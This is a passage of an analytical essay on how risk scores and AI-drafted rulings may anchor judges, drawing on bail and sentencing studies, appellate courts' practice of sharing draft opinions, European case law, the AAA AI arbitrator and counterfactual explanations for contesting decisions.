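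Requiring written reasons may not solve the problem. Some research suggests that people who must explain their choices rely less on anchors. But in one experiment, administrative law judges read that a plaintiff had seen a television court award $415,300 to someone in a similar situation. The median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000, and asking the judges to explain their awards didn't reduce the effect. Warnings don't look promising either. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat earlier findings about warnings, and neither found that a warning made people less susceptible to anchoring.

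### Risk scores in real courts

Researchers ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to find out how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real cases. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the estimates into a recommendation.

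*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which court staff calculated the score for everyone but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. In the interim data on 1,891 people, the judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 people whose scores stayed hidden (74.8 percent) and 705 of the 948 whose scores the judge saw (74.4 percent). At first sight, these similar rates suggest that the score had no effect.

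Seeing the formula's recommendation changed which defendants the judge required to post cash bail, but barely changed the overall rate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without seeing it and in 24.5 percent after seeing it. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it.

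The shifts add up to about 12 percentage points. That is roughly comparable to an anchoring index of 0.12, about a third of the index found for practising judges in the laboratory, although choosing between two options isn't the same as choosing a number of months. The trial may also understate the effect, because a judge who saw scores in half the cases could have learned how the formula scores cases and applied that to the rest.

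It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to offend, and requiring cash bail from someone who wouldn't have offended. Only the first kind can be observed. But because cases were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same share of people who wouldn't offend if released. If one group has fewer such people among those released, correspondingly more of them must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in total errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

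The calculation is short enough to do by hand with Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes:

- Without the score, 22.4 percent of arrestees got a signature bond and then committed a new crime. With it, 21.3 percent did, so mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points.
- Without the score, 52.4 percent got a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 53.1 percent did, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points.

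Using unrounded figures, total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a rise of 0.8 points. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Although the judge moved toward the recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant change in accuracy for any of the three outcomes.

The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, imposing cash bail on many more people who didn't need it. A large language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge. So a judge who often departs from a machine's recommendation isn't necessarily stubborn or biased, and an agency that treated rising agreement with the machine as a sign of success would be measuring the wrong thing.

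Virginia had a similar experience when it began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low-risk people out of prison or jail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) compared sentencing before and after the change. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low, but there was no clear reduction in reoffending. Judges also often departed from the recommendations, especially for young defendants. The formula counted youth as a risk, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency.

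### Why judges can disagree with a score and still follow it

The laboratory and field results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Experiments measure how far a number moves a judgment, while counts of departures measure how far the judgment ends up from the number. A judge can be strongly influenced by a number and still end up far from it. In the experiment with the computer science student, judges who heard a demand for 12 months gave 28 months on average. An auditor would have seen this as a sign of independence, since the judges more than doubled the figure, but they would probably have gone higher still if the student had asked for 34.

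A draft's effect also depends on the form of the decision. A draft that sways a judge by a few months changes any prison sentence, but a slight influence changes a bail decision only when the judge was close to undecided. The judge's goals matter as well, as with young defendants in Virginia, because the risk of reoffending is only part of what a judge considers at sentencing. Anchoring also seems weaker when several salient numbers are present, according to Palo Alto University's summary, and a judge in a real case may have sentencing guidelines and both lawyers' requests to consider.

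Judges may still not be independent in practice. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review covering four occupations, describes research on judges who set bail. Relevant facts such as a criminal record influenced their decisions in invented cases, but in real cases they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Rachlinski and colleagues likewise cite a study in which judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence more than 80 percent of the time. Such agreement is hard to interpret, since two people who read the same file may reach the same answer separately. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the formula in about 70 percent of cases without having seen its recommendation. Without a comparison like that, a court could easily mistake ordinary agreement for influence, or the reverse.

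### From a score to a written draft

*Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026) reports that when the Los Angeles court began testing Learned Hand, the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worried that reading a computer's tentative ruling could "predispose" a judge to the result. Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, shares the worry, but he also recalls throwing out some of his human research attorneys' work because he "didn't need a third bad brief". Judges can evidently reject a draft, but the research above concerns numbers and doesn't settle how much a written draft still influences a judge who has rejected it.

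One result suggests that a figure in a draft may influence the decision more than the argument around it. In an experiment Englich describes, participants read a shoplifting case in which the prosecutor demanded a high or low sentence and the defense made either three strong or three weak arguments. The demand affected the sentences participants chose, but the quality of the arguments didn't, even though participants could tell afterwards which arguments were strong. A draft order that proposes $200,000 in damages might therefore influence the judge mainly through the amount. If so, a court could remove much of that influence by having the machine leave the amount blank.

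That remedy wouldn't help with a draft that decides whether to grant a motion, and three short arguments are a poor substitute for a ruling. A written draft selects the facts, orders the issues and supplies sentences that the judge can keep. Experiments with ordinary writers suggest that this kind of help itself influences the writer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the experimenters had set up to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, found that suggestions had more effect when they appeared as people wrote than when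 people read similar points as fixed text. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them didn't help.

These results are a reason for concern because a judge who edits a draft is doing something between reading and writing. But they are weak evidence about judges, since the participants had no record to check and no appeal court above them, and many probably had no firm view on the subject. A judge with a full set of briefs, by contrast, has already read two opposing texts.

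A direct test for judges would be simple to design. Researchers could write two drafts from the same case file, one granting a motion and one denying it, and give each to half of a group of judges. If 60 percent of those with the first draft granted the motion and 40 percent of those with the second did, the draft would have moved the outcome by 20 percentage points, or an index of 0.2. A third group with no draft would show whether one draft influenced the judges more than the other. Surveys can't replace this test. The Home Office asked caseworkers how confident they were in its asylum summaries, but a caseworker can feel confident in a summary that has misled them, just as the German judges felt sure that the student's demand was irrelevant.

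### Deciding before reading the draft

An obvious remedy is for the official to reach a view before opening the draft, as in Schlegel's process, where the machine writes only after the court has chosen its position. Research on the order of demands offers some support for this. In one experiment that Englich reviews, the defense asked for one month and the prosecutor for either three or nine. The usual anchoring appeared when the prosecutor spoke first, but the prosecutor's figure had no detectable effect when the defense did. A judge's own provisional figure might protect against a machine's in the same way, although the protection in this experiment came from the defense's demand, which was itself an anchor and favored the defendant.

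Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested a possible remedy in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Some had to commit to an answer before they could see the AI's suggestion. With this and similar designs, people accepted wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy thinking hard. A court that required judges to commit to an answer first should expect some of them to resent the rule and look for ways around it.

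The judge's first view can also become an anchor. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which college students read a mock police file. Those who named a suspect early went on to look for evidence against that person and to interpret what they found as incriminating. A judge who commits too soon might likewise look only for the parts of a good draft that agree. Forming a view before reading the draft therefore suits cases where the judge has read the briefs and the machine adds little besides the writing. It doesn't suit asylum summaries, which are meant to spare the caseworker from reading the whole transcript, because a caseworker who had already read enough to decide wouldn't need the summary.

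Anchoring normally shows up only in comparisons between groups, so no affected person can prove that it happened in their own case. If the judge wrote down and dated a provisional outcome before reading the draft, that note would at least show whether the judge changed the outcome afterwards. The change might still be an improvement, but someone could ask about it.

### What disclosure would change

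Anchoring happens when the official reads the draft, whether or not anyone else sees it. The arrestees in Dane County didn't know whether the judge had their score, and the judge moved toward the recommendation anyway. The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues depended on the arrestees not knowing, because an arrestee who learned of the score might have behaved differently for that reason alone. It therefore measures the effect of giving a judge risk scores and a bail recommendation, not the effect of showing them to the arrestee. Kralik wants judges to tell litigants when they use such programs, which would let litigants object but wouldn't make the judge forget the figure.

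Disclosure could also anchor the affected person's lawyer. Englich and her colleagues gave defense lawyers a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months. The lawyers who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None of them said they had been trying to accommodate the prosecutor. When the researchers gave judges these recommendations along with the prosecutor's demands, the demands influenced the sentence mostly by changing what the defense lawyers recommended. A lawyer who reads a machine's recommendation before making a request might be anchored in the same way, which would weaken the judge's only correction to that recommendation.

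This is an argument for collecting the affected person's position before showing them the draft, and then letting them respond to it. Englich instead suggests having defense lawyers make their closing case, including the sentence they propose, before the prosecutor does. But Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), who experimented with the order of evidence and with provisional assessments of it, titled their paper *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*. An affected person who could speak twice wouldn't have to choose between going first and going last.

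Once the affected person has answered the draft, the official may correct it. Someone who points out a missing fact gives the judge a reason to recall the other side's evidence, which anchoring tends to suppress. The Law Project recommends that judges working alone do much the same by thinking of as many reasons as they can why a number is wrong. An opponent of the draft will usually be better at this and more motivated than the judge.

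But the official may defend the draft, having put it forward in public. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* reports a study in which judges were more likely to convict suspects they had detained themselves than suspects a colleague had detained, and trusted those suspects' statements less. The difference seems to come from having made the earlier decision themselves. A judge who hands over a machine's unedited memo may feel no more attached to it than to a colleague's decision and might give it up easily, but a judge who has edited the text and issued it as a tentative ruling has more to lose by changing it. How much good a reply does could then depend on how the court labels the draft and whether the judge must adopt it before anyone else sees it. Some appeal courts have shown lawyers draft opinions before argument, and their records offer evidence on how often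 judges change their minds.

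## What happened when appeal courts showed their draft opinions

Appeal court judges work mostly from the lawyers' written briefs, after which each side may get 15 minutes or so to argue in person. In about half of the American states' intermediate appeal courts, judges have some form of draft opinion before that argument begins, according to Hummels, in *Distributing Draft Decisions Before Oral Argument on Appeal*. In California, nearly every panel has an almost finished draft by then. Stein (2013), in *Tentative Oral Opinions*, traces this to a rule in the state constitution that stops judges' pay if they leave a case undecided for 90 days after the parties submit it. A judge who waited for the argument would have little time left to write. According to the California Court of Appeal's web page *Tentative Opinion Program*, these drafts often become the final opinion with little or no change,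 yet most courts don't let the lawyers see them.

Law clerks and staff attorneys often write the first draft of an opinion, which the judge then edits. They also write bench memos for the judges. Clerks are usually recent graduates who work for one judge, while staff attorneys work for the whole court. When Hummels studied an appeal court in Tucson, its six judges had nine clerks and six staff attorneys, and all 21 wrote drafts. Staff attorneys wrote the first version in most criminal appeals. So people who appeal have long been in the same position as litigants in the Learned Hand pilots, because the judge receives a text that the judge didn't write and the litigants can't answer.

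The best-known attempts to measure clerks' influence concern the US Supreme Court. Todd Peppers and Christopher Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, surveyed former clerks about their politics. They found that justices' votes leaned toward their clerks' views even after allowing for the justices' own. That could partly reflect hiring, because a justice whose views are shifting may choose different clerks. Adam Bonica and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, tried to separate influence from hiring by using the gap between when justices hire clerks and when the clerks start work. They found a modest influence on average and a larger one in close or high-profile cases, which they took as a sign that clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them. A state judge with a heavier caseload may delegate more. Thomas Hollenhorst, a California appeal justice,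 told Stein that he once filed 315 opinions in one year.

Robert Thompson, another California appeal justice, proposed in 1975 that courts send their drafts to the lawyers before argument. Other judges, he wrote, found the idea "as welcomed as a porcupine at a dog show". He gave four reasons for their resistance:

- They expected it to delay their cases.
- They worried that a panel would freeze into the position it had sent out.
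- They had a vague fear that the public would learn how much they depended on staff to write opinions.
- They didn't want oral argument to become a session of criticism of their own work.

Thompson thought these concerns were either wrong or outweighed by the benefits. The worry about freezing has lasted longest. *Tentative Rulings in California Trial Courts* (Konik, 2017) quotes his explanation that an open-minded judge can admit a mistake to colleagues in private, but the admission is public once the draft is out. The fear about staff applies most directly to machines, since a court that published a machine's draft would show people how much of the work a machine had done.

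### Two courts that sent the draft out

Division Two of the Arizona Court of Appeals, the Tucson court that Hummels studied, had used drafts internally for years. Lawyers could see the judges reading from something during argument, and one of them, Stanley Feldman, told the court it was only fair to share it. The court began sharing its drafts in 1982. One judge prepares the draft, and the other two judges and the lawyers receive it about a week before the argument. The judges don't normally confer or vote first. In bold type on the cover, the court warns the lawyers that only one judge prepared the draft and that it may change entirely. Either side can stop the court from sending the draft, and the court's clerk estimated that this happens in perhaps 5 percent of cases. A party who hopes to settle may object because the draft could favor the other side.

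California's program began in October 1990 in Division Two of the Fourth District, in Riverside. Death and retirement had cut the court from five justices to three, and Hollenhorst told Stein that they were trying to handle a caseload for six or seven. After an oral argument that all three considered a waste of time, they talked at the drinking fountain about how trial courts worked. Los Angeles trial judges had been issuing tentative rulings since Shirley Hufstedler introduced the practice there in the mid-1960s. The Riverside justices adopted it, but they send the lawyers a draft, which they call a tentative opinion, only if a majority of the panel votes for it. Otherwise the lawyers get a memo on the points that divide the judges.

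A losing lawyer replying to a draft in Tucson can hope to persuade two judges who haven't committed themselves, while one in Riverside has to change the mind of a judge who has already voted. Drafts should therefore change more often in Arizona, but a change there is weaker evidence that the lawyers caused it, because the other two judges might have disagreed with the draft anyway. A machine's memo that no judge has yet adopted is more like the Arizona draft, while a machine-written tentative ruling that a judge has edited is more like the California one.

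Patricia Escher, a staff attorney at the Tucson court, compared drafts with final decisions in 148 civil cases from 1986. The court changed the outcome in 8 cases (5 percent), changed only the text in 46, and changed nothing in 87. Six parties dropped their appeals after reading the draft, and the court cancelled the argument in one other case. The sample covers four of the court's six judges, because one had retired and another hadn't kept the drafts.

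Hummels repeated the exercise for 2002. By then the court was hearing argument in far fewer cases, 37 in a year with 1,023 filings. It sent out drafts in 34 of the 37, and the outcome changed in 4 (12 percent). At least 9 other drafts changed substantially, and all 34 changed in some way. In at least 17 cases, the final decision dealt with points the lawyers had made at argument.

The higher rate in 2002 doesn't show that the judges had become more open to persuasion. With only 34 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 percent. The court had also become much choosier about which cases it heard, so those cases were probably harder. One of the four changes followed a new US Supreme Court ruling, which would have changed the result whether or not anyone had seen the draft.

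The interviews are better evidence that replies can work. John Baade, a Tucson lawyer, told Hummels about a draft based on a misreading of an insurance contract. At oral argument, he used poster boards to show the draft's wording beside the contract's, and the court reversed the draft in his client's favor. He wouldn't have known about the mistake if he hadn't seen the draft.

Lawyers need time to prepare such a correction. In the 29 cases from 2002 with usable dates, they received the draft an average of 8.5 days before argument, but in seven of those cases they had less than two days. Another lawyer said that the court had more than once handed him the draft minutes before he was due to speak.

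### Did showing the draft make a difference?

Neither set of Arizona figures includes a group of cases in which the court kept its draft secret. For eight months from the fall of 1993 to the spring of 1994, the Riverside court and another California division both kept data. The other division also wrote drafts before argument but didn't share them. It wrote 122 drafts and changed one outcome. Riverside sent out 192 drafts. The parties waived argument in 78 of those cases, and the court changed four outcomes in the 114 that were argued. Riverside also substantially rewrote nine opinions, compared with three in the other division. Hollenhorst published the results in 1995 and concluded that there were clearly more changes when lawyers had a chance to comment.

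That conclusion depends partly on leaving out the waived cases. Lawyers who find a draft convincing are more likely to give up the argument, so the cases that remain are the ones where the draft looked weakest. The other division's lawyers never saw a draft, so they didn't have that reason to waive. Medical researchers avoid this problem by counting everyone they offered a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. If the waived cases are included, Riverside changed 4 of 192 outcomes, or 2.1 percent, instead of 3.5 percent.

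Either way, the numbers are very small. Fisher's exact test holds the total number of changes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split between the two courts at least as unlikely as the actual one. The result is the p-value in the table, and researchers usually rule out chance only when it is below 0.05. The rows on rewriting assume that all nine of Riverside's rewrites followed an argument.

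| What changed | Draft shown | Draft kept secret | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome, argued cases only | 4 of 114 (3.5%) | 1 of 122 (0.8%) | 0.20 |
| Outcome, all drafts | 4 of 192 (2.1%) | 1 of 122 (0.8%) | 0.65 |
| Substantial rewriting, argued cases only | 9 of 114 (7.9%) | 3 of 122 (2.5%) | 0.08 |
| Substantial rewriting, all drafts | 9 of 192 (4.7%) | 3 of 122 (2.5%) | 0.38 |

Chance could explain any of these differences. The study was also too small to find much: even if all five changed outcomes had come from Riverside, the p-value counting all the drafts would have been about 0.16. So the data are compatible both with disclosure having no effect and with it making a changed outcome several times more likely.

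Counting every draft probably makes changes look rarer than they were among the cases that lawyers ordinarily wanted to argue. Riverside sent drafts only to parties who had asked for oral argument, and when the program began, requests rose from about 38 to 70 percent of criminal appeals and from 78 to 82 percent of civil ones. Some lawyers probably asked for argument just to get the draft, which would have added weak cases to the 192.

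Nobody assigned cases to the two courts at random, and a larger study wouldn't have fixed that. The courts had different judges, who may have differed in how carefully they wrote drafts and how willing they were to revise them. Riverside's justices had also invented the program and knew that someone was collecting data on it. A single court could have run a much better test by sending out drafts only in even-numbered cases, as the Dane County researchers later did with risk scores.

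The study also can't show whether sending out a draft makes judges less willing to change their minds. Riverside kept its original outcome in 110 of the 114 argued cases, which could mean that the judges were stubborn or that their drafts were usually right. Hummels argues that the risk comes from writing a draft before argument, whether or not anyone else sees it, and that sharing the draft reduces that risk. Hollenhorst told him that a judge can't listen to a lawyer take an opinion apart, "and rightly so", and then issue the same opinion. This is plausible when the error is plain, as with the insurance contract, but less convincing on a question of judgment, where a judge can always find the criticism unpersuasive.

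In late 2011 an appeal division in Los Angeles tried to get the benefits of showing drafts without the risk. It began telling lawyers how it was leaning at the start of the argument, but gave them no text. One of its justices, Elizabeth Grimes, told Stein that judges become invested in opinions they draft. But that division also writes its opinions before argument, so its judges are already invested by the time they speak, and the lawyers learn the court's view too late to look anything up.

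Written drafts have spread slowly. *1st District considers issuing tentative rulings* (Daily Journal, 2019) reported that another California district had proposed a rule on them. More California panels now send them in some appeals, according to the appellate law firm GMSR, which tells lawyers that changes to the outcome or reasoning are rare but do happen. The firm also advises the losing side to ask for specific wording changes that would make the opinion less harmful. A lawyer who can't change the outcome may still be able to correct a damaging statement about the client.

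### What silence costs

The largest effect in the California figures is that about 40 percent of those who received a draft gave up oral argument. Many had good reasons, because someone who was winning had little to add and a client who was clearly losing could save the lawyer's fee. The justices also reported spending at least 50 percent less time on argument. Konik cites an estimate by another Riverside justice, Robert Timlin, that the program led parties to waive up to 20 percent of civil arguments, so waivers may have been more common in criminal cases or during the study.

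But nobody checked whether the drafts in the waived cases were right. If argument would have changed the result as often in those cases as in the argued ones, it would have done so for about three of the 78 parties. The true number is probably lower, since lawyers had the most reason to contest the weakest drafts. It would be higher if something other than the quality of the draft discouraged them from arguing.

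In a later case, Jose Pena was appealing a 13-year sentence for cocaine offenses when the Riverside court sent his lawyer a tentative opinion against him. In the accompanying notice, the court said that "oral argument will not aid the decision-making process" and that its essential work on the case was complete. The lawyer had 12 days to insist on oral argument. The court also warned that lawyers could not repeat points from their briefs and that it might punish those who ignored the notice. Since appeal courts can also refuse to consider points raised for the first time at oral argument, lawyers could safely say very little.

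Pena's lawyer didn't ask for an argument, and the court issued the draft as its final opinion almost word for word. The lawyer then objected that the opinion misstated facts about the police search, and said that the notice had deterred him from pointing this out in person. In *People v. Pena* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a court may send out a draft as long as the judges are willing to discard it if the lawyers persuade them. But it ordered the Riverside court to stop using the notice, which suggested that the judges had already decided and that lawyers might be penalized for asking for argument. It also sent Pena's case back for an argument.

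The Riverside court's next notice assured lawyers that the court was willing to amend or abandon the draft, but it still gave them 12 days and treated silence as a waiver. A court that showed people a machine's draft would also have to decide what to tell them and what to assume if they didn't answer. Pena's lawyer could spot a factual error and was still put off by a form letter. Someone without a lawyer would be easier to discourage, particularly if the draft was long and fluent.

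Failing to respond to a draft has more serious consequences in federal trial courts. A district judge can refer a motion or a prisoner's petition to a magistrate judge, a more junior judge who writes a report recommending how to rule. The parties get the full report and have 14 days to file specific written objections. The district judge must then decide afresh any part that someone has properly objected to, and can accept, reject or change the recommendation, hear more evidence or send the matter back. If nobody objects, the district judge isn't legally required to review the magistrate judge's conclusions. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the US Supreme Court also allowed appeal courts to refuse to hear arguments from people who hadn't objected in time.

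This is the most developed American model for answering a recommendation, because an objection requires the judge to act, whereas the judges in Tucson and Riverside only had to listen. But the model relies on the magistrate judge, who is a responsible official and may have heard the witnesses. If a machine made the recommendation and silence counted as acceptance, a case could be decided without any human having properly considered some of the issues. It would be safer to give people the right to object while still requiring the judge to review the parts that nobody disputes.

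New Mexico's appeal court has used a lighter version since 1975 for simpler cases. According to Konik, one judge sends the parties a proposed ruling of about a page and a half. The side that would win need not respond. If the losing side objects in writing, the judge can move the case to the ordinary calendar, propose a ruling on different grounds, or recommend that a panel of three adopt the original proposal. A short proposal is easier to answer than a full opinion, but it leaves out the statement of facts, where Baade and Pena's lawyer both found errors.

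### A European right to reply

In *Kress v. France* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a party must be able to answer an opinion that a court hears before it decides. The opinion came from the Government Commissioner at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Despite the title, the Commissioner was an independent member of the court who studied each case and recommended a result in public at the hearing. Marlène Kress, who had sued a hospital, complained that she hadn't seen the recommendation in advance and couldn't speak after it.

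The Strasbourg court rejected that part of her complaint because she had a fair chance to respond. Neither side nor the judges had received the text early, and lawyers could ask beforehand which way the Commissioner was leaning and send the judges a written note afterwards. But the court found a violation because the Commissioner then sat in on the judges' private deliberations. The Commissioner had no vote, but after arguing publicly against Kress's case, could appear to have another chance to do so where she couldn't answer.

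In *Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd v. France* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found it unfair that a judge's report and draft judgment went to the advocate-general, who advises France's highest ordinary court, but not to the parties. But in *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), it rejected a similar complaint about the Conseil d'État, holding that the reporting judge's draft was an internal working document that the parties had no right to discuss.

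A machine's draft could fall on either side of this line. A court would call it an internal working document, like a clerk's memo. A litigant could answer that no member of the court wrote it, that a private company built the system, and that its recommendation is given to the judges to influence them, much as the Commissioner's was. The litigant's argument is strongest when the machine recommends a result before the judge has formed a view.

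### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside the courts, already lets parties see some of a machine's output before the decision. It opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The system handles two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*).

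The table follows the order of steps in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product's web page.

| What the machine produces | Who reviews it | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of the claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties | Confirm or correct them |
| Summaries of the case, each side's position and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, then the arbitrator | The parties comment, and the arbitrator considers their comments |
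| Further summaries of the key issues | The arbitrator | Edit them |
| Analyses of the key issues | The arbitrator only | Give the machine feedback |
| A draft award | The arbitrator only | Revise it and issue the final award |

In answer to a direct question, the association says the parties see neither the analyses of the key issues nor the draft award. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the parties as validating or editing the machine's "case narrative and analysis", which suggests they see more than they do.

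The EU's top court made nearly the same division with the Dutch immigration memos, giving applicants access to the facts but not the legal analysis. Letting the parties check the summary should catch an exhibit the machine left out or a claim it got wrong. It won't catch an error that first appears in the analysis, such as a misreading of a contract clause that the summary quoted correctly. Baade found that kind of mistake in Tucson because he could read the draft. In the AI arbitrator's cases, only the human arbitrator can find it in time, and Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of a machine's work and accept conclusions they should question.

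The association advertises savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and at least 35 percent in cost. Neither figure measures how often arbitrators change the draft award, the kind of change Escher and Hummels counted in Tucson. Without seeing the draft, a losing party can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it. In Canada, a judge has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance in a case without obvious mistakes such as invented citations. An arbitration body that kept each draft award could at least let a court compare it with the final one.

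## What a person needs to see in order to contest a decision

Someone contesting an AI-assisted decision usually has to find out first that a machine played a part. Like John Baade in Tucson, they then have to find the error in the draft, show that it mattered, and raise it with people who can still change the result.

| Step | What would help most | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn that the official used a machine | A notice that arrives without a request | The notice may not mention what the machine did |
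| Find the error | The facts in the draft, next to the records they came from | The person may not know which facts matter |
| Show that the error mattered | The draft's conclusion, and a second run with the error corrected | The official may insist that the result would have been the same |
| Get someone to reconsider | A deadline, and a reviewer with the power to change the result | The reviewer may defer to the original decision |

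Each step depends on the one before. If half of the people who reached each of the four steps got past it, only about 6 percent of those with a wrong decision (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would get it corrected. An agency that handed over every draft and changed nothing else might get everyone past the first two steps, but three quarters of the wrong decisions would still stand.

### Advice for next time or grounds for a challenge

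Many of the explanations institutions offer don't help with these steps because they have a different purpose. Huang and Grote distinguish justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns whether an institution should use a model at all, and the institution has to prove its case. Recourse concerns the next decision. Contestability concerns a decision already made, and the affected person has to find the mistake.

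Recourse assumes that the decision was right and that both sides are cooperating. A person who contests a decision thinks it may be wrong, and faces an institution that could lose trust or end up in court if the error comes to light. Contesting a decision also requires different facts, because good advice concerns something the person can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns something they can't. Telling an applicant that she would have got the interview if she were three years younger is useless as advice, but it could help her lawyer argue age discrimination.

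Huang and Grote also consider whether the evidence must be strong enough to reverse the decision or just strong enough to make the institution review it. They adopt the lower standard, which requires only a serious possibility of error. This suits machine drafts, since someone who spots a missing fact can rarely prove that it would have changed the official's decision.

Their account covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. They leave out cases where a human has the final say because those are harder. An official may correct a bad recommendation or misuse a good one. An error in the draft may therefore not affect the decision, and a person who finds one still has to show that it did.

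### What counterfactual explanations miss

Huang and Grote examine whether counterfactual explanations, such as "approved if your income were $5,000 higher", would reveal each of several kinds of error.

Errors in the data are the simplest kind. In their example, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of monthly income. Aisha earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,600 on her debts, which is 32 percent. But the bank's file still lists a $600 monthly payment on a car loan she has paid off, so the system calculates her debt payments as $2,200, or 44 percent.

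The bank could truthfully tell Aisha that it would have approved her if she earned $5,500, since $2,200 is 40 percent of that income. She would learn nothing about the car loan and might start looking for a better-paid job. The bank could also truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with a ratio of 40 percent or less. Then she could work out her own ratio and see that something was wrong, though not what. Whether she discovers the error depends on which true statement the bank picks. As Huang and Grote point out, it would be much easier to show her the file and ask if it is correct.

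A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation helps him only because it happened to mention his diet and he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply.

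Counterfactuals seem most useful in discrimination cases, where "you would have got the interview if you were white" is nearly a complete argument. But they are rarely that direct. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him after personality tests. To make his case, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and that the illness would not affect how well he did the job.

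There are also too many counterfactuals to check. A model might treat white women and Black men fairly and still reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man. To rule that out, someone has to test each characteristic alone and in every combination. Two characteristics require three tests, five require 31, and ten require 1,023 (in general, 2ⁿ − 1). An institution that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones without lying.

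Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person ask the questions. Behm could have asked what would have happened if he had scored higher on the test, and then if he were of another race. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could expose other people's data or let someone rebuild the model. People would have to choose between testing their most plausible suspicions and spreading their questions over different kinds of facts. Many would need a case worker who knows the model and the law. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realized it was relevant to a personality test, just as a patient with a headache may not mention a change in diet until a doctor asks.

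Case workers are expensive, but Aisha's example suggests a useful first query that doesn't need an expert. She could enter her own true details into the system. If the bank's records are right, the system should refuse her again. If it approves her, the bank must have used different facts. This one query would expose any mistake in the file that had changed the result, even if she didn't know what the mistake was.

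### What should be enough to reverse a decision

Huang and Grote ask what would justify a second look. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, ask what should make an institution change its mind by its own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it settles for lending to people who are likely enough to repay. It doesn't know the true likelihood either and has to rely on a model and a file:

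- What the bank means to do: approve if p(x) > t
- What the bank does: approve if p̂(x̃) > t

Here x is the applicant's actual finances, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those finances will repay, and t is the lowest chance the bank will accept. The bank has only its recorded version of the facts, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂. A decision can go wrong because the record or the estimate is wrong. It can also go wrong when both are right, since some people repay when most others in their position would not.

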